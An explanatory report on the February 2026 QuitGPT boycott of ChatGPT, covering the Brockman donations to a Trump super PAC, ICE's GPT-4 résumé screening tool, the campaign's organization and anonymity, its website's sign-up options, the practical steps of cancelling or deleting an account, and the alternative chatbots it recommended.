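# How the QuitGPT boycott organized and spread online in February 2026

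## What set off the boycott (to January 2026)

QuitGPT is a boycott of ChatGPT, the US company OpenAI's chatbot, that began in late January 2026. Its organizers, who run the website quitgpt.org and several social media accounts, ask people to cancel their subscriptions and stop using the chatbot to protest the political ties of OpenAI's leadership. Most of the campaign's online growth came in February 2026, though it was still issuing statements in the middle of the year, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

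Much of the coverage conflated different counts, which this report keeps separate. A cancellation ends a paid subscription, usually to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, but doesn't delete the account or remove the app. An uninstall removes the app from a device, and app-analytics firms can only estimate the number of uninstalls. A sign-up is one person's entry in the form on quitgpt.org. The site's public counter tallied actions, which included sharing on social media as well as joining on the site. A view is one display or play of a post as the platform counts it, and one person can produce many.

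### The Brockman donation

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates. It pays for its own advertising and other campaigning instead, so the Federal Election Commission (FEC 2026) lists super PACs as "independent expenditure-only political committees". MAGA Inc. is the super PAC that supports Donald Trump. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported that Trump had attended MAGA Inc. fundraising events where dinner cost at least $1 million a plate.

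In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned super PAC. The press reported the gifts from the committee's accounts on 2 January 2026, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes the disclosure as the tipping point for many of the later organizers. *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, a Reuters story (Singh, 2026), put the committee's receipts from 1 July to 22 December at about $102 million. Brockman was the largest donor at $25 million, counting his wife's gift. Foris DAX, the operator of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million. Reuters described these gifts as nearly half of the total, but they add up to $56 million, which is more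 than half, as Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported.

The committee's other filings with the Federal Election Commission fit these figures. In MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers January to June, the committee declared $176.9 million in receipts and $196.1 million in cash at the end of June. The January 2026 report by MAGA Inc. (2026) opens with $304.4 million in cash. The balance therefore grew by $108.3 million in six months, and the committee must have raised at least that much, some of it presumably after 22 December. On that base the Brockmans' share is about 23 percent, against 24.5 percent of the $102 million, so "nearly a quarter" is fair either way. Measured against the whole of 2025 it drops to about 9 percent, because MAGA Inc. raised far more in the first half of the year,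 before the Brockmans had given anything. (The Commission also lists an older committee with the name Make America Great Again Inc., which passed $10.6 million to MAGA Inc. in April 2025 and ended the year empty. The Brockmans gave to the newer one.)

The organizers turned the gift into a slogan, calling OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors". That was correct for the half-year report, by a margin of $5 million, but not for 2025 as a whole. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, names Foris DAX as MAGA Inc.'s largest donor that year, with $30 million. On QuitGPT's website, as it stood on 3 February, the organizers explained what they meant by the slogan and acknowledged that Crypto.com had given $30 million over the year. Both rankings cover only donations to MAGA Inc. in 2025 and leave out donations towards Trump's election in 2024. The organizers also wrote on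 the site that OpenAI's people gave Trump 26 times more than any other major AI company. This figure apparently combines the Brockmans' $25 million with a $1 million gift from chief executive Sam Altman to Trump's inaugural fund.

It is less clear whether OpenAI should answer for its president's donations. Brockman was new to giving on this scale. His largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. That autumn he and his wife also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI industry figures that campaigns against politicians who want to regulate AI. That was about half of the $50.3 million the super PAC received in 2025, according to the FEC. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that the Brockmans support Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that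 the company does not direct it. But Brockman had told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the company, compared the two statements and quoted the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer, who said the point of a "personal capacity" gift is that the company can have it both ways.

Brockman's explanation strengthens the boycotters' case considerably, because he tied the gifts to OpenAI's purpose. But the money was not OpenAI's, so the organizers should have named Brockman, the company's president, rather than OpenAI as the top spender behind the AI super PAC.

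### The résumé tool

The second grievance concerned US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 28 January 2026 its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, posted a list of its AI uses. Federal agencies have to publish such lists, and a White House budget office memorandum had set that day as the start date for doing so, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The 200-odd entries included an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which ICE had started using that month. The tool uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to review and score the résumés of ICE applicants, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

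The tool scores job applications and has no part in finding or arresting immigrants. The inventory separately lists software that ICE uses for that work. ELITE, from the data company Palantir, helps deportation officers extract information from records, and Mobile Fortify checks faces and fingerprints against government files. The use of GPT-4 also doesn't prove by itself that OpenAI built the résumé tool or dealt with ICE directly. The organizers were right that GPT-4 powers ICE's résumé screening, but this is weak support for the much larger charge of "ICE enablers" that they made in the same set of answers.

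The department had labeled the tool high-impact, a category for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. But when ICE began using it, testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and a monitoring plan were all unfinished.

NBC News reported in January that AI screening software had sent ICE recruits into field offices without proper training. The software took words such as "officer" in a résumé as a sign of police experience, so a "compliance officer" could be placed in the short online course meant for veteran officers, according to Police1. FedScoop could not tell whether this software and the GPT-4 tool were the same, but the dates suggest they were not, since officials caught the error in the autumn of 2025 and the GPT-4 tool went into use in January 2026. An updated inventory in July 2026 listed the GPT-4 tool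 as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

A hiring tool would probably have upset few people in a quieter month, but in January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Nicole Good and then Alex Pretti during an immigration crackdown that had already caused a strong backlash. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* described scrutiny of ICE as reaching a new peak after Good's death, and noted that the agent who shot her had been with ICE for ten years and so had never gone through the AI screening. No one has shown a technical link between OpenAI and the shootings. The organizers drew a political one, accusing OpenAI's leaders of "cozying up to Trump while ICE is killing Americans".

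### Galloway's economic strike

The idea of protesting ICE by cancelling subscriptions was already circulating, largely because of Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University who co-hosts the technology podcast Pivot. In late January, Galloway, who was not one of QuitGPT's organizers, called for a one-month "economic strike" against large technology companies.

Galloway argues that Trump ignores public outrage, the courts and the press, and responds only to the market, as Above the Law's *Join the Resist and Unsubscribe Movement* (2026) summarizes it. Open Culture's *Scott Galloway Unveils “Resist and Unsubscribe,” an Action Plan for Consumers* (2026) bases this view on Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025, many of which he rolled back after markets swung sharply. The argument therefore calls for boycotting companies large enough to move the market. Seven technology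 companies make up more than a third of the market's value, while a few retailers would be too small to have that effect.

Galloway (2026) calculated in *The Algebra of Resistance* how much market value OpenAI would lose from one ChatGPT cancellation. A subscriber who cancels ChatGPT Plus withholds $240 a year. OpenAI was close to a funding round that would value it at about $850 billion, or some 42 times its revenue of $20 billion. At that ratio, one cancellation removes about $10,000 of market value. Galloway argued that enough cancellations would slow subscriber growth and lower the companies' value, and that chief executives with influence with Trump would then start to push back. He had particular executives in mind. The notes to *Scott Galloway*, an episode of the Bulwark podcast, mention that Apple's Tim Cook was at the White House for a film screening on the day Pretti died.

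The argument is weakest where it connects cancellations to the market. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in February 2026, so cancellations could not push down a share price for Trump to watch. Multiplying the revenue from one lost subscriber by 42 is also doubtful. Investors pay 42 times revenue because they expect growth, and one cancellation does not change that expectation, though a slowdown large enough for them to notice would. Even if each cancellation did remove $10,000 in value, more than 800,000 people would have to cancel to lower OpenAI's valuation by 1 percent. Galloway's best examples are companies with listed shares. T-Mobile lost $12 billion in market value in after-hours trading when it added 30,000 fewer phone subscribers than analysts expected, and Microsoft lost more than $350 billion on 29 January after growth in its cloud business slowed by one point. These cases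 show how harshly investors treat slower growth, but Galloway did not attribute either to a boycott.

Resist and Unsubscribe, the campaign he built on this argument, went live on 1 February. Fortune (2026) described it as a protest without marches or picket lines, in which people cancel subscriptions or delete apps. Besides OpenAI the targets included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix, Paramount and Uber, with a further group, among them AT&T, Comcast and Dell, that Galloway accused of enabling ICE. After 21 days and appearances in 30 media outlets he reported more than 1.5 million visits to the campaign's website. (He had asked ChatGPT, of all things, along with Claude, what so much traffic would have cost in advertising. The answer was $4.5 million to $8 million.)

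Galloway had no count of cancellations, so he assumed that 5 percent of visitors would unsubscribe, somewhat above the 2 to 4 percent who buy something on many shopping sites. At that rate, 1,400 of the 28,000 people who arrived from one NPR story would unsubscribe. If each canceled two services at roughly $250 a service, the lost sales would total $700,000, and the lost market value, at ten times revenue, would be $7 million. He estimated the campaign's total effect so far at $250 million. He did not show the calculation, but the same steps applied to a million visitors give that figure. The left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026) repeated the estimate a week later as proof that the boycott was working. Galloway was more careful, writing that most economic strikes fail and that $250 million was not yet enough to sway the executives.

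QuitGPT's plan needed fewer steps and did not depend on the stock market or Trump's reaction. Its organizers wanted to hurt one company, which they described as losing money and market share, badly enough to make other chief executives hesitate to support Trump. That is still a long shot, but the damage would at least fall on the company whose president made the donation. Galloway later refocused his campaign on ChatGPT, partly because of QuitGPT's example, according to an organizer interview in psstpsst's *Raving Against the Machine*.

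### Complaints about ChatGPT itself

Some subscribers had reasons to leave that were unrelated to Trump, including the quality of GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI had released in December 2025. Altman admitted that the company had "screwed up" the model's writing. The historian Rutger Bregman later cited this admission when he argued for the boycott in a Guardian article, which Transcend reposted. He wrote that Altman had admitted to botching "an element of the product", but only the linked source specified that this was its prose style.

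Another was GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner and devoted users. OpenAI had first removed it when GPT-5 was released in 2025, and was retiring it again in early 2026. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) distinguished the new political protest from anger over GPT-4o and over outages. Unlike GPT-4o's admirers, the organizers listed the model among the worst for reinforcing delusions, and they cited its users' distress at losing it as evidence that ChatGPT creates emotional dependence.

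Both camps could object to advertising. OpenAI was preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and QuitGPT listed this among its reasons to quit, along with emotional dependence and environmental damage. People were also posting on Reddit about cancelling for their own reasons. No count of cancellations would distinguish subscribers who left over GPT-4o from those who left over the Brockmans' $25 million.

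## Who organized QuitGPT, and was it leaderless? (from late January 2026)

MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties, from different parts of the US, had come together in late January to organize the boycott. Many were experienced campaigners, and few gave their names. On their website they called themselves "a group of democracy activists", worried that AI companies were contributing to authoritarianism in the US.

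The organizers later gave a more casual account to psstpsst, the newsletter of a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They said they felt Brockman's donation should have been a huge story, so they told their friends, who all said it was terrible and that they would just switch to another chatbot. The organizers then made "an Instagram post or two" and were shocked by the response. Both accounts can be true, since campaigners could also have started by telling their friends, but the interview makes the start sound more accidental than it was. By 3 February the group had a website with a demand, a contact address and an organizing committee that it was inviting others to join.

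### When the campaign began

Reports differ by about a month on when QuitGPT started. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) reports that it gained momentum from the start of January. According to MIT Technology Review, the organizers came together in late January, and according to Tom's Guide, the backlash was growing in early February.

The best estimate is that the campaign began in late January. The conversations among friends may go back to 2 January, when news of the Brockmans' gifts came out, but they were not yet a boycott. The earliest known copy of the QuitGPT website, from 3 February, already cited ICE's use of GPT-4 to screen résumés, which the Department of Homeland Security had disclosed on 28 January. The organizers must therefore have finished that text between those two dates, although they could have put up a shorter version earlier. The boycott became widely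 visible online in early February.

The boycott was about a month old when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal at the end of February, and the organizers did not mention the Pentagon in the website text of 3 or 17 February. News of OpenAI's ties with the Pentagon therefore cannot explain the founding, although The New Arab also connects the campaign's emergence to that news.

### From Signal chats to an open Discord

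Some of the early organizers joined through people they already knew. Simon Rosenblum-Larson, a labor organizer in Wisconsin and one of the few to give his name, told MIT Technology Review that he had heard about the campaign in activists' group chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Recruiting through such chats is quick because their members already know how to run a campaign, and fairly safe because someone can usually vouch for a newcomer. But it reaches only activists and people who know them.

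The organizers used QuitGPT's website to invite others to join them, and they changed the invitation within two weeks. On 3 February, under the question "Who's organizing this?", they invited any interested organization to email the campaign and join "the organizing committee", an offer they described as "open to all". By 17 February the answer no longer mentioned the committee. QuitGPT now told visitors: "Some of us have spoken out publicly and some are anonymous." Anyone who wanted to organize could join the campaign's server on Discord, a group chat platform, and "brainstorm together". People who wanted to collaborate could still email.

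The 3 February wording describes a coalition in which established groups send representatives to a committee, while the later wording describes a volunteer campaign that individuals can join. The wording probably changed because the boycott had spread widely in between, mostly to individuals with ChatGPT accounts rather than leaders of organizations. The organizers may have kept their committee and stopped advertising it. It is unclear whether any outside organization ever joined, as the site listed none on either date.

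The open Discord server also let people join from farther away. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT*, a page on the British consumer group's website, repeated the organizers' description of themselves and gave the Discord invitation to readers, who were unlikely to be in a Signal chat with activists in Wisconsin. The organizers told psstpsst that many people in tech had thanked them, and that some had talked about leaving their jobs to join the campaign. They also said they had collaborated with several coalitions of tech workers, but did not name them.

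### Why some organizers stayed anonymous

MIT Technology Review reported that some organizers withheld their names for fear of retaliation, because OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofit advocates in 2025.

Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported the best-known case. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticized OpenAI's restructuring plan and had worked on SB 53, a California law requiring large AI developers to publish safety information. OpenAI sent the subpoena as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company for abandoning its original mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but Calvin said Musk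 did not fund the group. He also said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

OpenAI denied trying to intimidate anyone. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. He also said that sending subpoenas through a sheriff was normal and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Concern about rivals explains the questions about Musk and Encode's funding better than it explains the demand for messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

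Tyler Johnston's experience is closer to what QuitGPT's organizers might have expected for themselves, because Johnston's group, the Midas Project, monitors and criticizes AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston and the group. According to Goldman, Johnston said the company had in effect demanded the names of everyone the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including reporters, congressional offices, and former OpenAI employees. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after the news coverage. Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. By October, NBC News had counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits.

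A demand as broad as the one Johnston described would expose an activist's contacts along with the activist, a serious problem for a group that recruits through private chats. Resisting it would also cost money. Encode had its own lawyer and told OpenAI that it would not turn over any documents. A few dozen people in their teens and twenties, with no known legal staff, would have found it much harder to refuse.

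The fear was reasonable, but nothing the organizers have reported since confirms it. OpenAI sent the 2025 subpoenas before QuitGPT existed and tied them to the Musk lawsuit, which did not involve QuitGPT. When psstpsst asked about retaliation, the organizers said they had received no explicit threats from companies. They said someone had hacked the website and taken it down three or four times, but they did not name a culprit.

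Some organizers may also have stayed anonymous to protect their careers or friendships. At a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, a reporter for the technology newsletter Platformer met an organizer who wore a cardboard robot mask and gave his name only as "The Last Friendly Robot". He had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

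### Money and backing

Anonymity makes the campaign's finances hard to check. Neither the organizers' interviews with psstpsst and the New Arab nor the website text of 3 and 17 February mentions a funder, parent organization or paid staff. Someone may still have paid for the campaign, but a website, a Discord server and an Instagram account cost very little, so volunteers could have started QuitGPT without a backer.

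Outsiders interested in funding the boycott did not seem to know either. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* raised the idea of financing it, "if money is even needed". The post appeared in late February on a forum for effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good. The writer thought Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, probably could not fund the boycott because of a conflict of interest involving Anthropic, the maker of the rival chatbot Claude.

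That worry would apply to any donor with a stake in a competitor. The organizers recommended Claude and Google's Gemini as better alternatives to ChatGPT, so money from investors in Anthropic or Google would badly damage their claim to be acting for democracy. There is no evidence that they received any. But saying who funds them, if anyone does, would help their case, especially as they are asking people to judge OpenAI by where its president's money goes.

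### How leaderless was it?

Tom's Guide called QuitGPT a "decentralized campaign", and TechRadar attributed it to "a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers". Both labels suggest that it was leaderless, which is fair in the sense that no one has emerged as its head and no published account describes ranks or elected officers. But QuitGPT clearly had people who made its decisions.

The organizers ran the campaign's one official website and its social media accounts. Between 3 and 17 February, they rewrote the site's answer about who they were and revised their list of alternative chatbots. They also changed the heading above their demand from "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism", but kept the demand itself the same. Only people with access to the site could make these changes, though a newcomer on Discord could presumably suggest them.

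The same is true of Instagram, where GameRevolution's *Here's Why 'QuitGPT' Campaign is Trending* noted a joint post by the campaign's account and the actor Mark Ruffalo that sent people to quitgpt.org. Instagram requires both account holders to agree to a joint post, so someone was able to agree on QuitGPT's behalf. Control of the accounts mattered because the organizers credit social media with driving the campaign's early growth. It is not publicly known how many people had that control or how they settled disagreements.

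The organizers also set the demands. In February they wrote that they would stop pushing the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC". By the time of the psstpsst interview, after the Pentagon deal, they were also demanding that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They wanted proof that OpenAI had met the demands, and they no longer mentioned donations to Republicans in general. They did not describe holding a vote or otherwise consulting the people who had signed up. By spring, someone who had joined in early February over the Brockmans' $25 million was part of a boycott with a much wider purpose. The organizers could change the terms for ending the boycott, but they could not control whether people resubscribed.

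Responsibility for talking to the press was more spread out. Rosenblum-Larson spoke under his own name, a masked man spoke to Platformer, and unnamed organizers spoke to psstpsst. The New Arab quoted an unnamed "QuitGPT spokesperson", which suggests some agreement about who could speak for the campaign. The organizers were still speaking as a group in June, when they put out a statement on OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, according to Tom's Guide. They counted Ruffalo, the former congressman Jamaal Bowman and the former New York mayor Bill de Blasio among their supporters, but presented them as people drawn to the movement and not as its leaders.

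QuitGPT was least strict about who could act under its name. Fuzznoise, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, planned a "QuitGPT rave", and other supporters arranged a party in Vermont for the same day. The organizers welcomed both events, and nothing in their account suggests that either group needed permission. Anyone could also post the slogan on Reddit or Instagram without contacting the people behind the website.

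As a result, people gathered under the QuitGPT name for purposes the organizers did not share. KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026) named "the activist group QuitGPT" as the host of the 3 March protest, but the few dozen people who came had very different aims. David Krueger, a computer science professor who believes AI could cause human extinction, told Platformer that he wanted to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". The organizers told psstpsst that their movement was not anti-AI, and most of the protesters Platformer interviewed used AI regularly. The reporter concluded that the crowd was not yet a coalition.

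Later that month, QuitGPT members joined nearly 200 people in San Francisco to call for a pause in the development of advanced AI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). QuitGPT's organizers did not include a pause among the demands they listed to psstpsst. The members may have gone on their own, or the organizers may have supported another group's march.

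The press label "decentralized" describes participation in QuitGPT accurately, since people could join, promote or reinterpret the boycott wherever they were. It is misleading about control, because the organizers kept the website, the main accounts and the official demands. The other press label, "loose coalition", fits if it means a coalition of individuals rather than organizations, which is how TechRadar used it and what MIT Technology Review found. On 3 February the organizers hoped for a coalition of organizations, but there is little sign that they got one.

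### Campus and school groups

The local groups that formed later were also started by people acting on their own, who then contacted the organizers. The organizers told psstpsst that they had counterparts at Harvard, Stanford, Middlebury, Columbia, Northeastern and the University of Edinburgh. They gave no membership figures, so a university could be on the list because of a single student. In April the campaign's spokesperson told the New Arab that students had been contacting QuitGPT about petitions for their universities to "divest from OpenAI", and compared this to the demands of the recent pro-Palestinian campus encampments.

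Only the Edinburgh case can be partly checked against an outside report. According to the organizers, one person there was inspired to act and collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than a million dollars a year. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026) confirms an open letter with more than 350 signatures by 25 March. If this was the same letter, it could easily have reached 500 later.

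But the article describes a letter from academics and other members of the university, backed by several of its AI experts, and mentions neither QuitGPT nor the Brockmans' donation. The contract was about to expire, and the signatories were asking the university not to renew it. Their complaints about the Pentagon and the environment overlapped with the boycott's, but the rest were mostly about matters closer to a university, such as data breaches, the low pay of content moderators and Edinburgh's own rules on AI and purchasing. OpenAI called the letter's claims misleading, and the university said it would discuss the concerns with the letter's writers. QuitGPT may have inspired the person who started the letter, as the organizers say, but the staff had many reasons of their own, and it would be a stretch to count all the signatories as part of the boycott.

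The organizers' favorite example was a group of high school students from a conservative town in Minnesota, who had approached them through a mutual friend. "It wasn't our idea initially," the organizers said, but they wanted to "activate" the students because the campaign needed young people. The students handed out stickers and flyers at a table at a protest, then began trying to start QuitGPT clubs in high schools across the state. An organizer who was joining their calls said five more students turned up each time.

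## What the campaign's website asked people to do (February 2026)

The organizers sent people to quitgpt.org from both Signal chats and Instagram. Most of the site's February text survives in two copies that other websites stored on 3 and 17 February. Neither copy includes the sign-up form, but people who saw it at the time described its options.

When someone shared a link to the campaign's website, the preview showed the title "OpenAI Execs are Trump's Biggest Donors", followed by the instructions "Join the movement. Delete ChatGPT. Cancel your subscription. It's time to quit." This preview appears in *A “QuitGPT” campaign is urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions*, Beep's post on the discussion site Lemmy.

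Visitors to the site first saw a counter of how many people had joined, then a section headed "Ways to Participate". Those who signed up apparently got a "You're In" welcome message and a request to spread the word. Further down, the site had questions and answers, a list of complaints about OpenAI, the campaign's demand, and a "Copy & Share" tool.

### The sign-up form

Visitors could take part by quitting ChatGPT outright, cancelling a paid subscription or telling others about the boycott on social media, according to Futurism. They could also choose more than one of these. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the form had several boxes and that only one was "I cancelled my subscription". (This is the effective altruism forum post mentioned earlier. Its title had "strong" instead of "decent" until another commenter objected that the case was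 nothing of the kind.)

Offering several options made sense because most ChatGPT users had no subscription to cancel. Only about 5 percent of its more than 800 million users, or about 40 million people, paid for one in 2025, according to *Resist and Unsubscribe* (Galloway, 2026). But a sign-up could mean that someone had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription or that they had promised to share a post, and no description of the form mentions any check on whether people did what they ticked.

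The same commenter, who used the free version, asked whether giving it up would hurt OpenAI. Serving free users takes computing power, so the company saves money when one leaves, though investors may lose confidence if many do. The organizers' argument depended heavily on ChatGPT's market share, which free users help to sustain. OpenAI had also begun showing advertisements by late February, and each free user who left reduced the audience for them. Free users were therefore worth recruiting, but losing a subscriber hurt OpenAI more directly.

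### Cancelling, deleting and uninstalling

The text of the two mirror copies contains no step-by-step instructions for cancelling, although the original site may have linked to some. Tom's Guide wrote that the campaign was spreading through "dedicated websites" where people pledged to drop their subscriptions, but only quitgpt.org is known to have taken such pledges. Tom's Guide probably also meant the site of Galloway's separate campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, since its long list of services to drop included ChatGPT Plus and Team, a version for small groups. Open Culture reported that Galloway's site had links for unsubscribing quickly.

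Galloway's site later recommended QuitGPT to anyone who was "a one-action kind of person", though it mistakenly encouraged readers to "quit QuitGPT". The site also pointed them to a calculator that Risto Lahdesmaki built to estimate the financial effect of each cancellation.

Other guides to leaving ChatGPT came from technology publications and at least one competitor, the Swiss privacy company Proton, which promotes its own chatbot. Proton's *How to delete your ChatGPT account* also covers cancelling the subscription and exporting data.

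The site's phrase "Delete ChatGPT" could mean removing the app or deleting the account. These have different effects, and neither is a sure way to stop paying.

| Step | Payments | Account and chats |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting chats | Continue | Remain, and the user gets a copy |
| Cancelling the subscription | Stop from the next renewal | Remain, and the free version still works |
| Deleting the account | Stop if OpenAI bills the user directly, but continue through Apple | OpenAI deletes them within 30 days, with some exceptions |
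| Removing the app | Continue | Remain |

According to OpenAI's *Canceling your ChatGPT subscription*, people who signed up on ChatGPT's website have to cancel in its billing settings, and those who subscribed through Apple or Google have to cancel through that company. Subscribers should cancel at least 24 hours before the next billing date. They normally keep the paid features until the end of the billing period and get no automatic refund, so a wave of cancellations in early February would have reduced OpenAI's income gradually over the following month.

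People who cancelled could also tell OpenAI why they were leaving. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, got a survey asking what the company could do to keep him as a customer, and answered, "Don't support the fascist regime."

Canceling a ChatGPT subscription is not enough for someone who objects to OpenAI having their data, because it does not delete their chats. OpenAI may also keep using new conversations to train its models unless the user turns that off in a separate setting, as Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)* explains.

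Deleting the account is permanent. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, the company removes the data within 30 days, except for a limited set that it may keep where the law requires or permits. The person can still use ChatGPT without signing in, so deleting the account doesn't guarantee that they have quit.

OpenAI's own instructions contradicted each other until at least June 2026. That month, *How do I cancel my ChatGPT subscription?* told users that deleting an account would cancel the subscription and end billing, but *How to delete your account in the ChatGPT iOS app?* warned that subscriptions bought through Apple would continue. An iPhone user who read only the first page could have deleted the account and kept paying. OpenAI has since added the warning about Apple to its cancellation instructions.

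Anyone who wants to keep their old conversations should export them before deleting anything. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. If the user requested it in ChatGPT's settings, the download link lasts 24 hours and works only while they are signed in to the same account. Someone who deletes their account the same day they request an export could therefore lose their conversations. Android Authority advises checking that the downloaded file isn't corrupted, and cancelling the subscription before asking OpenAI to delete the account. A careful exit can take a week, although Bregman wrote that switching takes ten seconds, which may be true of opening another chatbot.

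Deleting the app does the least, because it doesn't cancel a paid subscription. Suppose a woman pays for ChatGPT Plus through Apple, and her subscription renews on the 20th of each month. On 10 February she reads about the Brockmans' donation, deletes the app and ticks the box on quitgpt.org for people who will stop using ChatGPT. Apple still charges her $20 on 20 February, and if she never checks her statements, she will pay $240 over a year. Deleting her OpenAI account wouldn't stop the charges either. If she had canceled in Apple's subscription settings on 10 February, she would have kept Plus for ten more days and paid nothing further.

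In the campaign's terms, a subscriber who signs up and uninstalls the app but keeps her subscription counts as a sign-up and an uninstall, but not a cancellation. Until she cancels, OpenAI is slightly better off, because it collects her subscription fee without having to answer her questions.

### The recommended alternatives

On 3 February QuitGPT told people who "really need a chatbot" to use an open-source model, one whose code or trained model is free for others to use and adapt. It gave "the privacy-minded Confer" as an example and added that "even Claude or Gemini are better than ChatGPT".

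By 17 February QuitGPT was recommending Confer, Alpine and Lumo as "higher privacy and open-source alternatives". Gemini and Claude had become "alternate corporate options". Farrant reported in the Euronews article *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that all five were still on the site in early March.

The organizers didn't explain who made the smaller chatbots or what "higher privacy" meant. Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, the co-founder of Signal. Its privacy claim rests on users keeping their own encryption keys and on the model running in a sealed part of the server, which is meant to keep even Confer's operators from reading the chats. Proton, which makes Lumo, says it keeps no logs of conversations and encrypts saved chats so that it can't read them. The organizers also recommended Alpine, without naming its maker or describing any privacy features.

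The organizers listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude because they could do most of what ChatGPT does. They made no privacy claim for either. A subscriber who depends on ChatGPT for work is more likely to leave if the replacement is equally good, so including both chatbots was sensible for a mass boycott, even though the organizers disliked "big AI companies".

On 17 February the campaign strongly advised against switching to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, "for the obvious reasons". Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, about ten times what the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc.

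### The complaints about OpenAI

The organizers listed six main reasons to quit. The first, "Bankrolling Trump & Buying Elections," covered the Brockmans' donation and the AI industry's super PAC. The other five were psychosis among users, emotional dependence, advertising, environmental damage, and OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission. For more on the company, they sent readers to the OpenAI Files, a collection of criticism compiled with help from the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed.

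Some of the website's evidence did not fully support the headings it appeared under. Under "Triggering Psychosis & Breaks from Reality", the organizers cited OpenAI's estimate that about half a million weekly users, or roughly one in 1,600, showed signs of mania or psychosis. The estimate doesn't show how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT, and some would have had symptoms anyway. The claim that nearly one in five Americans had used AI for romantic companionship was about AI in general, not OpenAI in particular.

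The organizers also gave two figures for the effort against AI regulation without explaining the difference. They said in one answer that OpenAI was spending $50 million to stop states from regulating AI, but in their list of reasons they described a super PAC of more than $125 million.

A long list of complaints gives more people a reason to join, since someone unmoved by a political donation might still care about their electricity bill. But several of these complaints also apply to the companies QuitGPT recommended. Google, for instance, builds large data centers and makes most of its money from advertising.

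### Why ChatGPT alone?

The organizers included the question "Aren't all the AI companies bad? Why ChatGPT?" on their site. They answered it mainly by citing the Brockmans' donation and ICE's résumé tool.

They also thought OpenAI was unusually easy to hurt. ChatGPT was the biggest chatbot in the world, but it was losing market share, its users were mostly young and progressive, and many of them didn't know there were alternatives. "We can push OpenAI over the edge," the organizers wrote. If they made an example of ChatGPT, other chief executives would "think twice before they get in bed with Trump".

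OpenAI was losing money, though the boycotters disagreed about how much. The organizers wrote that it was "losing 3x more than they earn". Bregman, in the LinkedIn post quoted on the effective altruism forum, wrote that it spent $3 for every $1 it earned, which would be a loss of $2 per dollar of revenue. He also expected it to lose $14 billion in 2026, which would be a loss of 70 cents per dollar on the $20 billion in revenue that Galloway used in his calculations. On any of these figures, OpenAI needed investors' money to keep going, so a visible loss of subscribers could have worried its investors. But on the lowest figure, it looks much further from "the edge".

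Bregman said ChatGPT's market share fell from 69 to 45 percent in a year. This supports the claim that people were willing to switch, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT was shrinking, because a company can lose share in a fast-growing market while still gaining users.

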